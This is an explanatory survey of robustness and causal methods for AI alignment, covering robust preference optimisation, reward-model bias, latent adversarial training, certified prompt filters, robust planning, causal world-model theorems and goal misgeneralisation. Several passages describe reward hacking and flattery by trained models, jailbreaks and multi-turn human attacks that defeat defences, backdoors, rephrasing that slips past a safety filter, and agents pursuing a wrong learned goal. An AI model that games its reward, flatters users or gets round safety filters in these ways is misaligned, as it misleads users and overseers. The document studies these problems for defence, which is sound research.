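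Robustness also appeared to need much more data. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the fitted parameters falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many for ordinary DPO. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) has since proved the faster rate for both methods, under simplifying assumptions about the model and the coverage of the data.

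In their test of changing preferences, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text. They then shifted the preferences towards anger. DPO did best when the preferences stayed close to those in training but got much worse as the preferences shifted further, while both robust methods remained stable.

Xu and colleagues also trained three Llama models and scored them on general benchmarks, as Jian and Yang did later. The table shows instruction-following scores, with the best setting reported for each robust method.

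| Model | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO | DPO, Jian and Yang | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 56% | 51.3% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 74% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 75% | 75.4% | 79.6% |

On the largest model, ordinary DPO in the later study did as well as KLDPO in the earlier one. The two teams prepared their training data differently, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that part of KLDPO's large gain came from a weak baseline. KLDPO also lowered the 8B model's score on a multistep reasoning test from 44% to 36% or less.

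TPO treats each source of change separately. The mix of groups may move by a limited amount, as in group DRO. For the prompts, an inner search shifts each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that raises the loss. For the preferences, up to a share $\rho$ of the labels may flip. Flipping a label changes the loss from $\varphi(m)$ to $\varphi(-m)$, an increase of exactly $m$, so the worst-case loss is

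$$\varphi(m)+\rho\,\max(m,0).$$

Ordinary DPO keeps lowering its loss by increasing the margin. The modified loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where the model gives the preferred answer a $1-\rho$ chance of winning. With $\rho=0.05$, training aims for 95% confidence rather than certainty. This protects against overconfidence, but it doesn't identify which preferences will reverse. If patients come to prefer short answers, a model trained this way will still favour thorough ones, only less strongly.

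Jian and Yang tested TPO on preferences about emotional text. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and altered the preferences. With all three shifts at once, a model with half a billion parameters predicted 82.6% of preferences correctly after DPO, 84.2% after WDPO and 85.3% after TPO. In the worst group, the figures were 76.4%, 78.8% and 79.9%. TPO also had the highest average accuracy on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but WDPO did worse than ordinary DPO there under every shift, so its advantage on the smaller model did not carry over. The tests covered only the three levels of shift that TPO was built to handle.

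Some changes to labels are errors or sabotage. When Jian and Yang reversed labels at random, a method designed for that kind of error did best, but TPO did best when they reversed the clearest preferences at high rates. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and Liu, 2026) addresses errors in rankings of several answers. The worst-case ranking puts the answers in ascending order of the model's current scores, so training doesn't need to search all the possible rankings (120 for five answers). The method improved results with noisy rankings and largely preserved them with clean ones.

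DRTO splits each answer the model writes during training into segments, at words where the model's prediction was uncertain, and gives more weight to the segments with the highest loss. Jin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics and compared DRTO with the same token-level method without the worst-case step. The chi-squared version of DRTO raised accuracy from 73.2% to 78.7% on school arithmetic, from 66.0% to 66.8% on the same kind of problem in Spanish, and from 18.0% to 22.4% on harder competition problems. When this version treated each answer as a single segment, it scored 18.6% on the competition problems, so dividing the answers accounted for most of that gain.

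These gains were largest on the problems closest to the training data and smallest when the language changed. Jin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences. They also point out that DRTO has no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

### Why reward models score the wrong features

A robust loss doesn't help if the model learns the wrong reason for a preference. Suppose preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer. A reward model might then give one point for accuracy and 0.1 points for each extra paragraph, and still predict most human choices correctly. Training a language model to maximise this score causes a distribution shift, because the model learns to write answers much longer than those that people compared. An inaccurate answer with 11 extra paragraphs scores higher than an accurate one with none, so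 the model can get a high score without the quality that the score should measure, which is called reward hacking.

From a causal point of view, length, format and flattery are spurious features, which predict the label without making an answer better. They may also cause the label, since annotators may prefer an answer because it flatters them. The causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has an arrow directly from the spurious factor to the human label. A method that looked only for causes of the label could therefore keep flattery. Someone has to decide that flattery should not count, because the data don't show whether it should.

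### Penalising a named factor

Wang and colleagues want a reward model that is counterfactually invariant. If $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been with the spurious factor set to $z$, the model must satisfy

$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))\qquad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

For length, this means that a shorter or longer version of the same answer gets the same score. Such versions are hard to produce, so Wang and colleagues enforce a weaker condition, that scores are statistically independent of length. They sort answers into bins by length and compare the distributions of scores between bins. They then add a penalty to the reward model's usual loss:

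$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big]+\lambda\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{MMD}(P_j,P_k).$$

$P_j$ is the distribution of scores in bin $j$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same. A conditional version of the method compares the distributions separately for preferred and rejected answers.

Independence does not guarantee invariance. Suppose half the answers are long and half are short, and each group is split equally between formal and informal answers. A reward model gives one point to long formal answers and short informal ones, and zero to the rest. Half the answers in each length group score a point, so the scores are independent of length and the penalty is zero. Yet changing any answer's length while keeping its style changes its score.

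Independence is necessary only if the factor is unrelated to real quality in the data, as it is in Wang and colleagues' causal diagram. In their test of flattery, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. A perfect judge of correctness would therefore score flattering answers higher on average and would incur the unconditional penalty. The conditional version avoids this problem, which may explain why it did much better.

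After RLHF with an ordinary reward model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. A prompt drops out of this count if even one of its 50 answers omits the phrase, so flattery may have fallen by less than these percentages did.

The penalty can also remove useful information. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version nearly eliminated a bias linked to mentions of price and raised accuracy at judging whether a review was positive. On film reviews, it also reduced bias, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 60%. The unconditional version raised accuracy on film reviews to 88% but removed less of the bias.

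Both versions protect only against factors that the developer has named and can measure. If a reward model has learned to favour both length and bullet points, a penalty that removes the preference for length may leave the preference for bullet points in place.

### Writing counterfactual answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model to name what makes an answer good instead of asking a developer to list what should not matter. Their method, Crome, then builds extra training pairs:

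1. The language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The method takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Both are now useless, so the pair gets the label "tie".
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and a new reward model trains on these together with the original comparisons.

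When two answers are labelled a tie, the loss is lowest if their scores are equal. Any difference in length, format or tone between the answers should then stop affecting the scores, even if nobody has identified it. This is an advantage over penalising named factors. However, the ties only train the reward model to ignore style when both answers are irrelevant, so it could still favour the longer of two relevant answers.

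Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a real quality never changes a spurious one. Adding a missing warning to a medical answer breaks the second assumption, because it also makes the answer longer. Crome's ties include rewritten pairs partly for this reason, but the theorem does not cover them.

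In the main experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new answers. With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the base, Crome averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 82.5% for an earlier data-augmentation method called RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Crome's largest gain over RRM was in the safety category, from 74.7% to 87.1%. When a weaker model wrote the answers, Crome's average fell to 85.2%, still above RRM, so the method does not depend entirely on a strong model to write them.

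A related benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. Crome did better than the earlier methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of Crome's lead over RRM on the altered texts therefore came from its higher accuracy on RewardBench rather than from a smaller drop.

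Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers, which tests whether having more answers to choose from leads to more reward hacking. With four answers, a language-model judge rated Crome's choice above the ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases and below it in 14%, with ties making up the rest. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome kept its advantage as the number of answers grew, although reinforcement learning can search for flaws much more extensively than choosing among 32 answers does.

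### Separating the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, CausalRM, that is meant to need neither a list of spurious factors nor a set of rewritten answers. CausalRM turns a prompt and answer into an internal representation $h$, which an encoder divides into two parts. One part, $z^c$, is meant to hold the causal information, and the other, $z^{nc}$, everything else. The reward depends only on $z^c$, and a penalty limits how much information $z^c$ can carry. To prevent the encoder from discarding information, another network must reconstruct $h$ from both parts.

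An adversary then learns to predict human preferences from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. This is meant to keep information relevant to the reward out of the non-causal part.

This procedure cannot directly identify spurious features. If length predicts the label, the adversary can use it, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from $z^{nc}$. The training of $z^c$ also rewards anything that predicts the label, including length. The limit on information may remove weak or redundant shortcuts, but not necessarily strong ones. The procedure therefore separates features that predict the labels from those that do not, which need not match the distinction between causal and spurious features.

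CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. Its scores hardly varied with answer length on mathematics problems. To test whether a stock opening phrase would mislead reward models, Yang and colleagues added one to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in testing. An ordinary reward model trained this way was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on unaltered data. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but does not separate it, lost 4.0 points, and CausalRM lost 1.7. Limiting information may therefore account for much of CausalRM's protection.

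The benefit carried over to the language models that Yang and colleagues trained with these rewards. On mathematics problems from outside the training data, accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary reward model, 88.5% with GoalRM, a competing method, and 89.6% with CausalRM. The language model trained with InfoRM scored only 49.9%, because it learned to raise the predicted reward while its answers got worse. InfoRM's resistance to one known shortcut was evidently a poor predictor of how it would hold up under reinforcement learning.

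### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training takes another approach to failures that nobody has listed. Ordinary adversarial training needs to find the inputs that cause a failure, but many different prompts may lead to similar activations inside the network. Developers may then be able to train against those activations without finding the prompts. If $f_1$ is the part of the network before a chosen layer and $f_2$ the part after it, the problem is

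$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Training alternates between the same two steps as ordinary adversarial training, but applies the change $\delta$ to the activations instead of the input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) tested this method on image classification, text classification and text generation. The method usually gave better robustness to new kinds of attack and better performance on ordinary data than adversarial training on inputs.

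In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) gave the inner search a specific goal, such as making the model comply with a harmful request. They trained the model to refuse anyway, and mixed in ordinary examples to keep it useful. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than models trained with a strong earlier defence, and the training used far less computing. The method also helped remove backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger), even when the trigger was unknown.

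Later tests found failures outside the protected set. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested several defended models, including one trained with this method, against people who attacked over whole conversations. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests in a standard test, although the defences had reported failure rates below 10% under automated single-message attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that the training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions of a Llama 2 model's activations. The model better resisted interference based on other models' activations, but was more vulnerable to interference based on its own.

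The size limit $\varepsilon$ has no clear meaning in terms of prompts, so a developer can't tell which conversations produce activations inside the ball. The inner search is also approximate. The method may cover failures that nobody anticipated, but it therefore provides no certificate that it does.

### Certificates for text

Certificates for images usually cover small changes to pixel values, whereas a prompt changes by whole words or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for attacks that add text to a harmful request. A safety filter checks the prompt and shortened versions of it, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

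Suppose the system must withstand up to 20 tokens added to the end of a harmful request. A filter checks the full prompt, then the versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 texts must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, adding up to 20 tokens at the end cannot hide it. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered more than 90% of the harmful prompts tested.

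The number of checks grows quickly if an attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions, the system has to check 166,751 texts. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt by mistake. The certificate covers only additions, so an attacker can still get past the filter by rephrasing the request in a way the filter does not detect.

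## What do the two approaches guarantee for agents that act over time?

The tests of language models above mostly scored one answer at a time, but when an agent acts repeatedly, errors about the environment's dynamics can build up. Robust optimisation can guarantee such an agent a minimum expected return, provided the dynamics stay within a stated set. The main causal result instead shows what an agent must have learned if it adapts well to enough shifts.

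### Planning for the worst dynamics

The standard model of an agent acting over time is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. For software that adjusts a patient's drug dose every hour, the state is the patient's condition and the action is the dose. An ordinary planner estimates the probabilities from data and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

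A robust MDP replaces each estimate with an uncertainty set $U(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities. The value $V(s)$ is the highest expected total that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The planner can start with any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the true values.

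Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 6 and a risky action that gives 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. If the estimate is $p=0.8$, the risky action has an expected reward of 8, and an ordinary planner takes it. If $p$ may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the risky action's lowest expected reward is 5, so a robust planner takes the safe action. This lowers the expected reward by 2 if $p$ is in fact 0.8. The robust planner's guarantee also depends on the range containing the true $p$. With a range of 0.65 to 0.9, it would take the risky action because the lowest expected reward would be 6.5, but the actual expected reward would be only 5 if $p$ were 0.5.

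A modest range for the probability of success $p$ at each step can make a long plan look almost worthless in the worst case. If a plan needs ten successes in a row, its chance of working is about 11% when $p=0.8$ but only 0.1% when $p=0.5$.

The equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the worst-case probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. The planner can then solve each minimum on its own, whereas the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. But the separately chosen probabilities can be impossible in combination. Suppose the share $p$ of patients who absorb a drug quickly is between 0.5 and 0.9, and a two-step treatment yields a reward of 10 with probability $p$ at the first step and 10 with probability $1-p$ at the second. Without discounting, its expected total is 10 for every $p$. A rectangular planner assumes $p=0.5$ at the first step and $p=0.9$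 at the second, calculates a total of $5+1=6$, and would reject the treatment for a safe alternative worth 8. Distance balls have the same fault when they include distributions that no real change could produce.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead describes shifts as interventions on a causal model. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities as it acts. The paper proves that, over a finite number of steps, the value function keeps the mathematical form that standard methods for planning with partly hidden states rely on.

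In the one-step example, suppose the agent thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The risky action has an expected value of 7, so the agent tries it first. If the action fails, the probability that $p$ is 0.5 rises to 83%, the risky action's expected value falls to about 5.7, and the agent switches to the safe one. This agent is less cautious than the worst-case planner and can learn from experience, but it has no guaranteed minimum of 6 and cannot recognise a shift that is missing from its list.

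### What an agent must have learned if it adapts well

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible in that environment. This agent may use a different policy for each intervention, whereas the worst-case planner follows one policy for the whole set.

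The theorem applies to a causal diagram with one decision, one utility and a set of environment variables, some of which the agent can see. The observer knows the utility function. The decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the utility, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not the dosing software. The theorem also requires that no single policy is best under every distribution, since otherwise the agent could adapt without knowing anything.

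The shifts are mixtures of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or turning every "yes" into "no". A mixture applies several of these, each with some probability. The agent must do well under all such mixtures on all the environment variables, including those it can't see, and also when some of its inputs are missing.

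If the agent is optimal under all these shifts, its policies determine the exact causal diagram and probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies.

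The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose an agent must say whether a patient is healthy or ill without seeing any records, and scores 1 if it is right. 70% of patients are healthy if nobody smokes, and 10% are if everybody does. These percentages come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). An observer knows neither percentage and sees only the agent's answers.

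The observer tells the agent that, with probability $q$, nobody smokes, and that otherwise an intervention has made every patient ill. The answer "healthy" is then right with probability $0.7q$, and "ill" with probability $1-0.7q$. An optimal agent switches between them where the two are equal, at $q=5/7$. The observer can find this point by trying many values of $q$, and then calculate

$$P(\text{healthy}\mid do(\text{nobody smokes}))=\frac{1}{2q}=0.7 .$$

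A second series of questions mixes a world where everybody smokes with one where every patient is healthy. The agent now switches at $q=5/9$, which implies a 90% chance of illness when everybody smokes. Because setting the smoking rate changes the chance of illness, the observer can conclude without any patient data that smoking is a cause of it.

For longer causal chains, the observer first recovers the variables that directly affect the utility, then uses those results to recover the causes of those variables, and continues back through the diagram. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the same intuition from the agent's side, which is that the agent has to take account of each link in the chain to keep the utility high under every disturbance.

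An imperfect agent may not switch at exactly the optimal point, which makes the observer's estimate less precise. With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent in the example could switch anywhere between $q=0.68$ and $q=0.75$, and the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.67 to 0.74. The observer may miss causal effects smaller than such errors. Still, in simulations with 1,000 random environments, Richens and Everitt recovered the causal diagram much more accurately than chance from agents with fairly high regret.

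### Limits and extensions of the theorem

An agent can be robust in the worst-case sense without meeting the theorem's condition. The planner that always takes the safe action is guaranteed 6, but its regret is 3 when $p$ is 0.9. Its choice is the same for every $p$, so an observer could not learn $p$ from it. Guaranteeing a minimum result requires much less knowledge of the environment than staying close to the best possible result.

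The theorem also gives no method for training a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. For example, an agent with records from only one accurate analyser and no further assumptions could not adapt to every shift in the blood marker. An agent that handles a smaller family of shifts may need only part of the causal model. The theorem shows only that the agent's policies contain the same information as the causal model, not that the model exists as a separate component inside the agent.

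*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that results of this kind treat the agent as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy. Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem still applies to an agent that infers the shift for itself, because that agent could equally be told what the shift is. In practice, inferring the shift may be the hardest part. The recovery procedure is also far from a practical audit because it requires unlimited exact queries to the policy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point and lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem.

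Later work has removed some of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the environment, such as the dosing software. Its algorithm relies on optimal policies. The version in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* does not recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision directly affects, which for dosing software would include the patient's response to the drug.

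Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new environments. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment whose dynamics never change. It can pursue any combination of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, with a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An observer can then recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

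$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "at most $k$ successes in $n$ attempts" and "more than $k$", and notes the value of $k$ at which its preference changes. For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error bound is about 0.11 with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 with 201. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, even 201 sub-goals give an error bound of 0.01, as large as $P$ itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about a dangerous outcome that happens once in a hundred attempts.

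In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned the transition probabilities at all. An agent that can pursue any goal in one environment may still lack the causal knowledge to adapt to another. If two variables always change together, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until an intervention makes them change separately.

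*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. For example, an agent that bets well on future events must be able to tell apart histories that lead to different predictions.

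### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An observer who sees an agent's choices under every intervention can recover the agent's causal model, but a developer usually sees its choices only in training and testing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much those choices reveal about what the agent will do after a shift. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training.

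In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The system then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything in the training data, including how blood pressure and recovery vary together under each treatment. The table shows the recovery rates the models predict.

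| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

No amount of testing in the training environment would distinguish these two systems. The data show how patients with naturally good blood pressure respond to each treatment, but not how the other 60% would respond if a drug improved their blood pressure. The overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% under treatment A and from 40% to 100% under treatment B. B's recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher.

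Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision. In a case as simple as this one, let $\pi$ be the share of patients who already have good blood pressure, and let $g$ be the amount by which one treatment's recovery rate exceeds the other's among them. The observer can rule out the worse treatment only if

$$\pi g>1-\pi .$$

Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, the condition the shift imposes must already hold for more than half the patients in training. If 90% had good blood pressure and the recovery rates among them differed by 30 percentage points, the left side would be 0.27 and the right side 0.1, so the prediction would be safe. Behaviour is therefore a good guide to shifts that impose a condition already common in training, but a poor one when that condition was rare.

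Data from environments where someone has already intervened on some variables can narrow the range. If the system learns that the mechanism behind blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data contain. The range also widens if the system pursues a proxy for recovery, a problem related to goal misgeneralisation. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, past behaviour gives no information about the system's choice after the shift.

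Even without a shift, some questions about a system's internal model can't be answered from its behaviour. One definition of fairness requires that the predicted outcome for a person would be the same if that person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone is never enough to determine whether a system's model meets this definition. Behaviour provides somewhat more information about harm, which here means that a patient would have done better under the other treatment. In the example, the system's model could imply that choosing B over A harms between 0% and 40% of patients.

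### Does causal confusion limit what scaling can fix?

These results bear on a dispute about scaling, which means training larger models on more data. Some AI safety researchers argue that scaling will not remove causal confusion, where a model is wrong about what causes what, as long as developers train models by ordinary risk minimisation on a fixed dataset.

The argument starts with a hidden cause. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% when it is not, and the data do not record the weather. If it is sunny on 80% of the occasions when people wear shorts, a model learns that they buy ice cream 77% of the time. In a place where it is sunny on only 20% of those occasions, the right answer is 38%. Adding data from many places, without labels for the place, changes the average the model learns but does not make the model right everywhere.

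A model that only predicts ice cream sales can use shorts effectively as a clue. An agent that hands out shorts to sell more ice cream will fail, because shorts do not cause the purchases. The agent's own actions create situations in which the old correlations no longer hold, and a fixed dataset contains no examples of what those actions do. Language models can make a similar mistake with their own text. If a model trained on doctors' notes writes a wrong diagnosis, it may treat the diagnosis as evidence that a doctor had seen test results supporting it, and continue the note accordingly.

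Critics reply that a large model can often infer the hidden cause from context. For example, a mention of sunscreen suggests that the weather is sunny. Such clues weaken the argument where they are available, but without labels or experiments the model may be unable to identify the real hidden cause among several candidates. Critics also argue that larger models compress their data better, and that true causal relations summarise varied data more compactly than a collection of shortcuts. Scaling may therefore favour causal relations, but it does not help when a causal and a non-causal model fit the data equally well.

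Models may also learn about causes from text, as people do when they learn science by reading. The training data of language models include textbooks, explanations of why correlation is not causation, and reports of experiments. A report of a randomised trial contains the result of an intervention, even though the model itself did not intervene. The theorems about passive data therefore do not rule out language models learning causal relations. Sceptics doubt that a model that can explain these relations will reliably use them in its own decisions, and there may be no relevant experiment to read about when a situation is new.

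The remaining reply is that models can learn from acting. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) gives a convergence proof for an agent that keeps a probability for each candidate causal diagram and chooses interventions to distinguish between them. The proof assumes that the true diagram is among the candidates, that some intervention can distinguish it from each of the others, and that each result is more likely to be right than wrong. An agent that writes software can often meet these conditions by running its code, but a medical agent cannot freely experiment on patients.

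The original argument was about models trained only on fixed data, but developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks where they act and see the results. Such training can correct causal mistakes that affect those tasks. If developers instead collect new data and repeat ordinary training on them, the model may learn the shortcuts that work in the new data. Whether training on actions removes causal confusion in general depends on how many of the relevant mechanisms the agent gets to change. This also determines how much of a causal model Richens and Everitt's theorem requires.

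## Why do these guarantees not add up to broad safety?

A broadly safe system would avoid serious harm in any conditions it met. Robust and causal methods guarantee only that one measured loss stays below a limit while conditions stay within a stated set. There are five obstacles to closing this gap by enlarging the set or collecting many separate guarantees. The set can never include everything, the system may have learned the wrong goal, harm often comes from long sequences of actions, people and systems react to a deployed model, and large models with open-ended tasks are hard to verify.

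### No model does well in every possible world

The proof needs only two imaginary worlds. A hospital has trained a model on adults and is about to use it on children. Adults' records are identical in the two worlds. In the first world, children with a high reading on a blood marker have a disease and the others don't. In the second, it is the other way round. Because the training data are the same, any training method produces the same model $f$ in both worlds. Whatever $f$ predicts for a child is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates among children satisfy

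$$\mathrm{err}_1(f)+\mathrm{err}_2(f)=1,$$

and at least one of them is 50% or more.

More adult records would not help, and neither would children's records without diagnoses, because both kinds of record look the same in either world. The argument therefore covers domain adaptation, in which a developer has inputs from the new setting but no outcomes. It also covers adults, because the relation between marker and disease could reverse among them after training. Christiansen and colleagues' example of diet and poverty has the same structure.

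The proof works even if neither world is likely. A doctor might rule out the second one immediately, but would be using knowledge from outside the training data.

If the developer puts both worlds in the set, the lowest possible worst-case error is 50%, which a coin toss achieves by being perfectly stable but useless. Smaller sets can have a similar effect. Suppose a model that is always right in training can refer patients to a doctor instead of answering, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a referral. If the developer plans for the relation to reverse in up to 5% of patients, who could be of any kind, the model should answer for every patient to minimise its worst-case loss. If the limit is 15%, it should refer every patient.

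A milder drawback is that robust image classifiers are less accurate than standard ones on unaltered photographs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax".

### Competence can survive a shift when the goal does not

A guarantee applies to the loss the developer measures, so a model trained on recorded diagnoses may reliably pursue the wrong target. An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

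When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The training data contained a version of the two-world problem, because reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward on every level.

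A further test showed how hard it can be to identify the goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept moving right. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

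Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the misleading feature.

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes measuring robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended goal. On this view, making a system's capabilities more robust may make it less safe if it has the wrong goal, because it would remain competent in new situations instead of becoming confused. For example, training the CoinRun agent against more dangerous enemies would make it better at reaching the end of the level but would not teach it to collect the coin.

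Worst-case training can also target the goal itself. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider an agent whose total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1. If only 1% of training levels distinguish the true goal from a substitute, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce such an agent. They minimise the worst-case regret instead:

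$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and an adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$. If the policy ignores the true goal, the adversary concentrates on the levels that expose this failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent can see which level it is in, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under every mix of levels. Using reward alone instead of regret can fail because the adversary may choose levels where no policy can score well.

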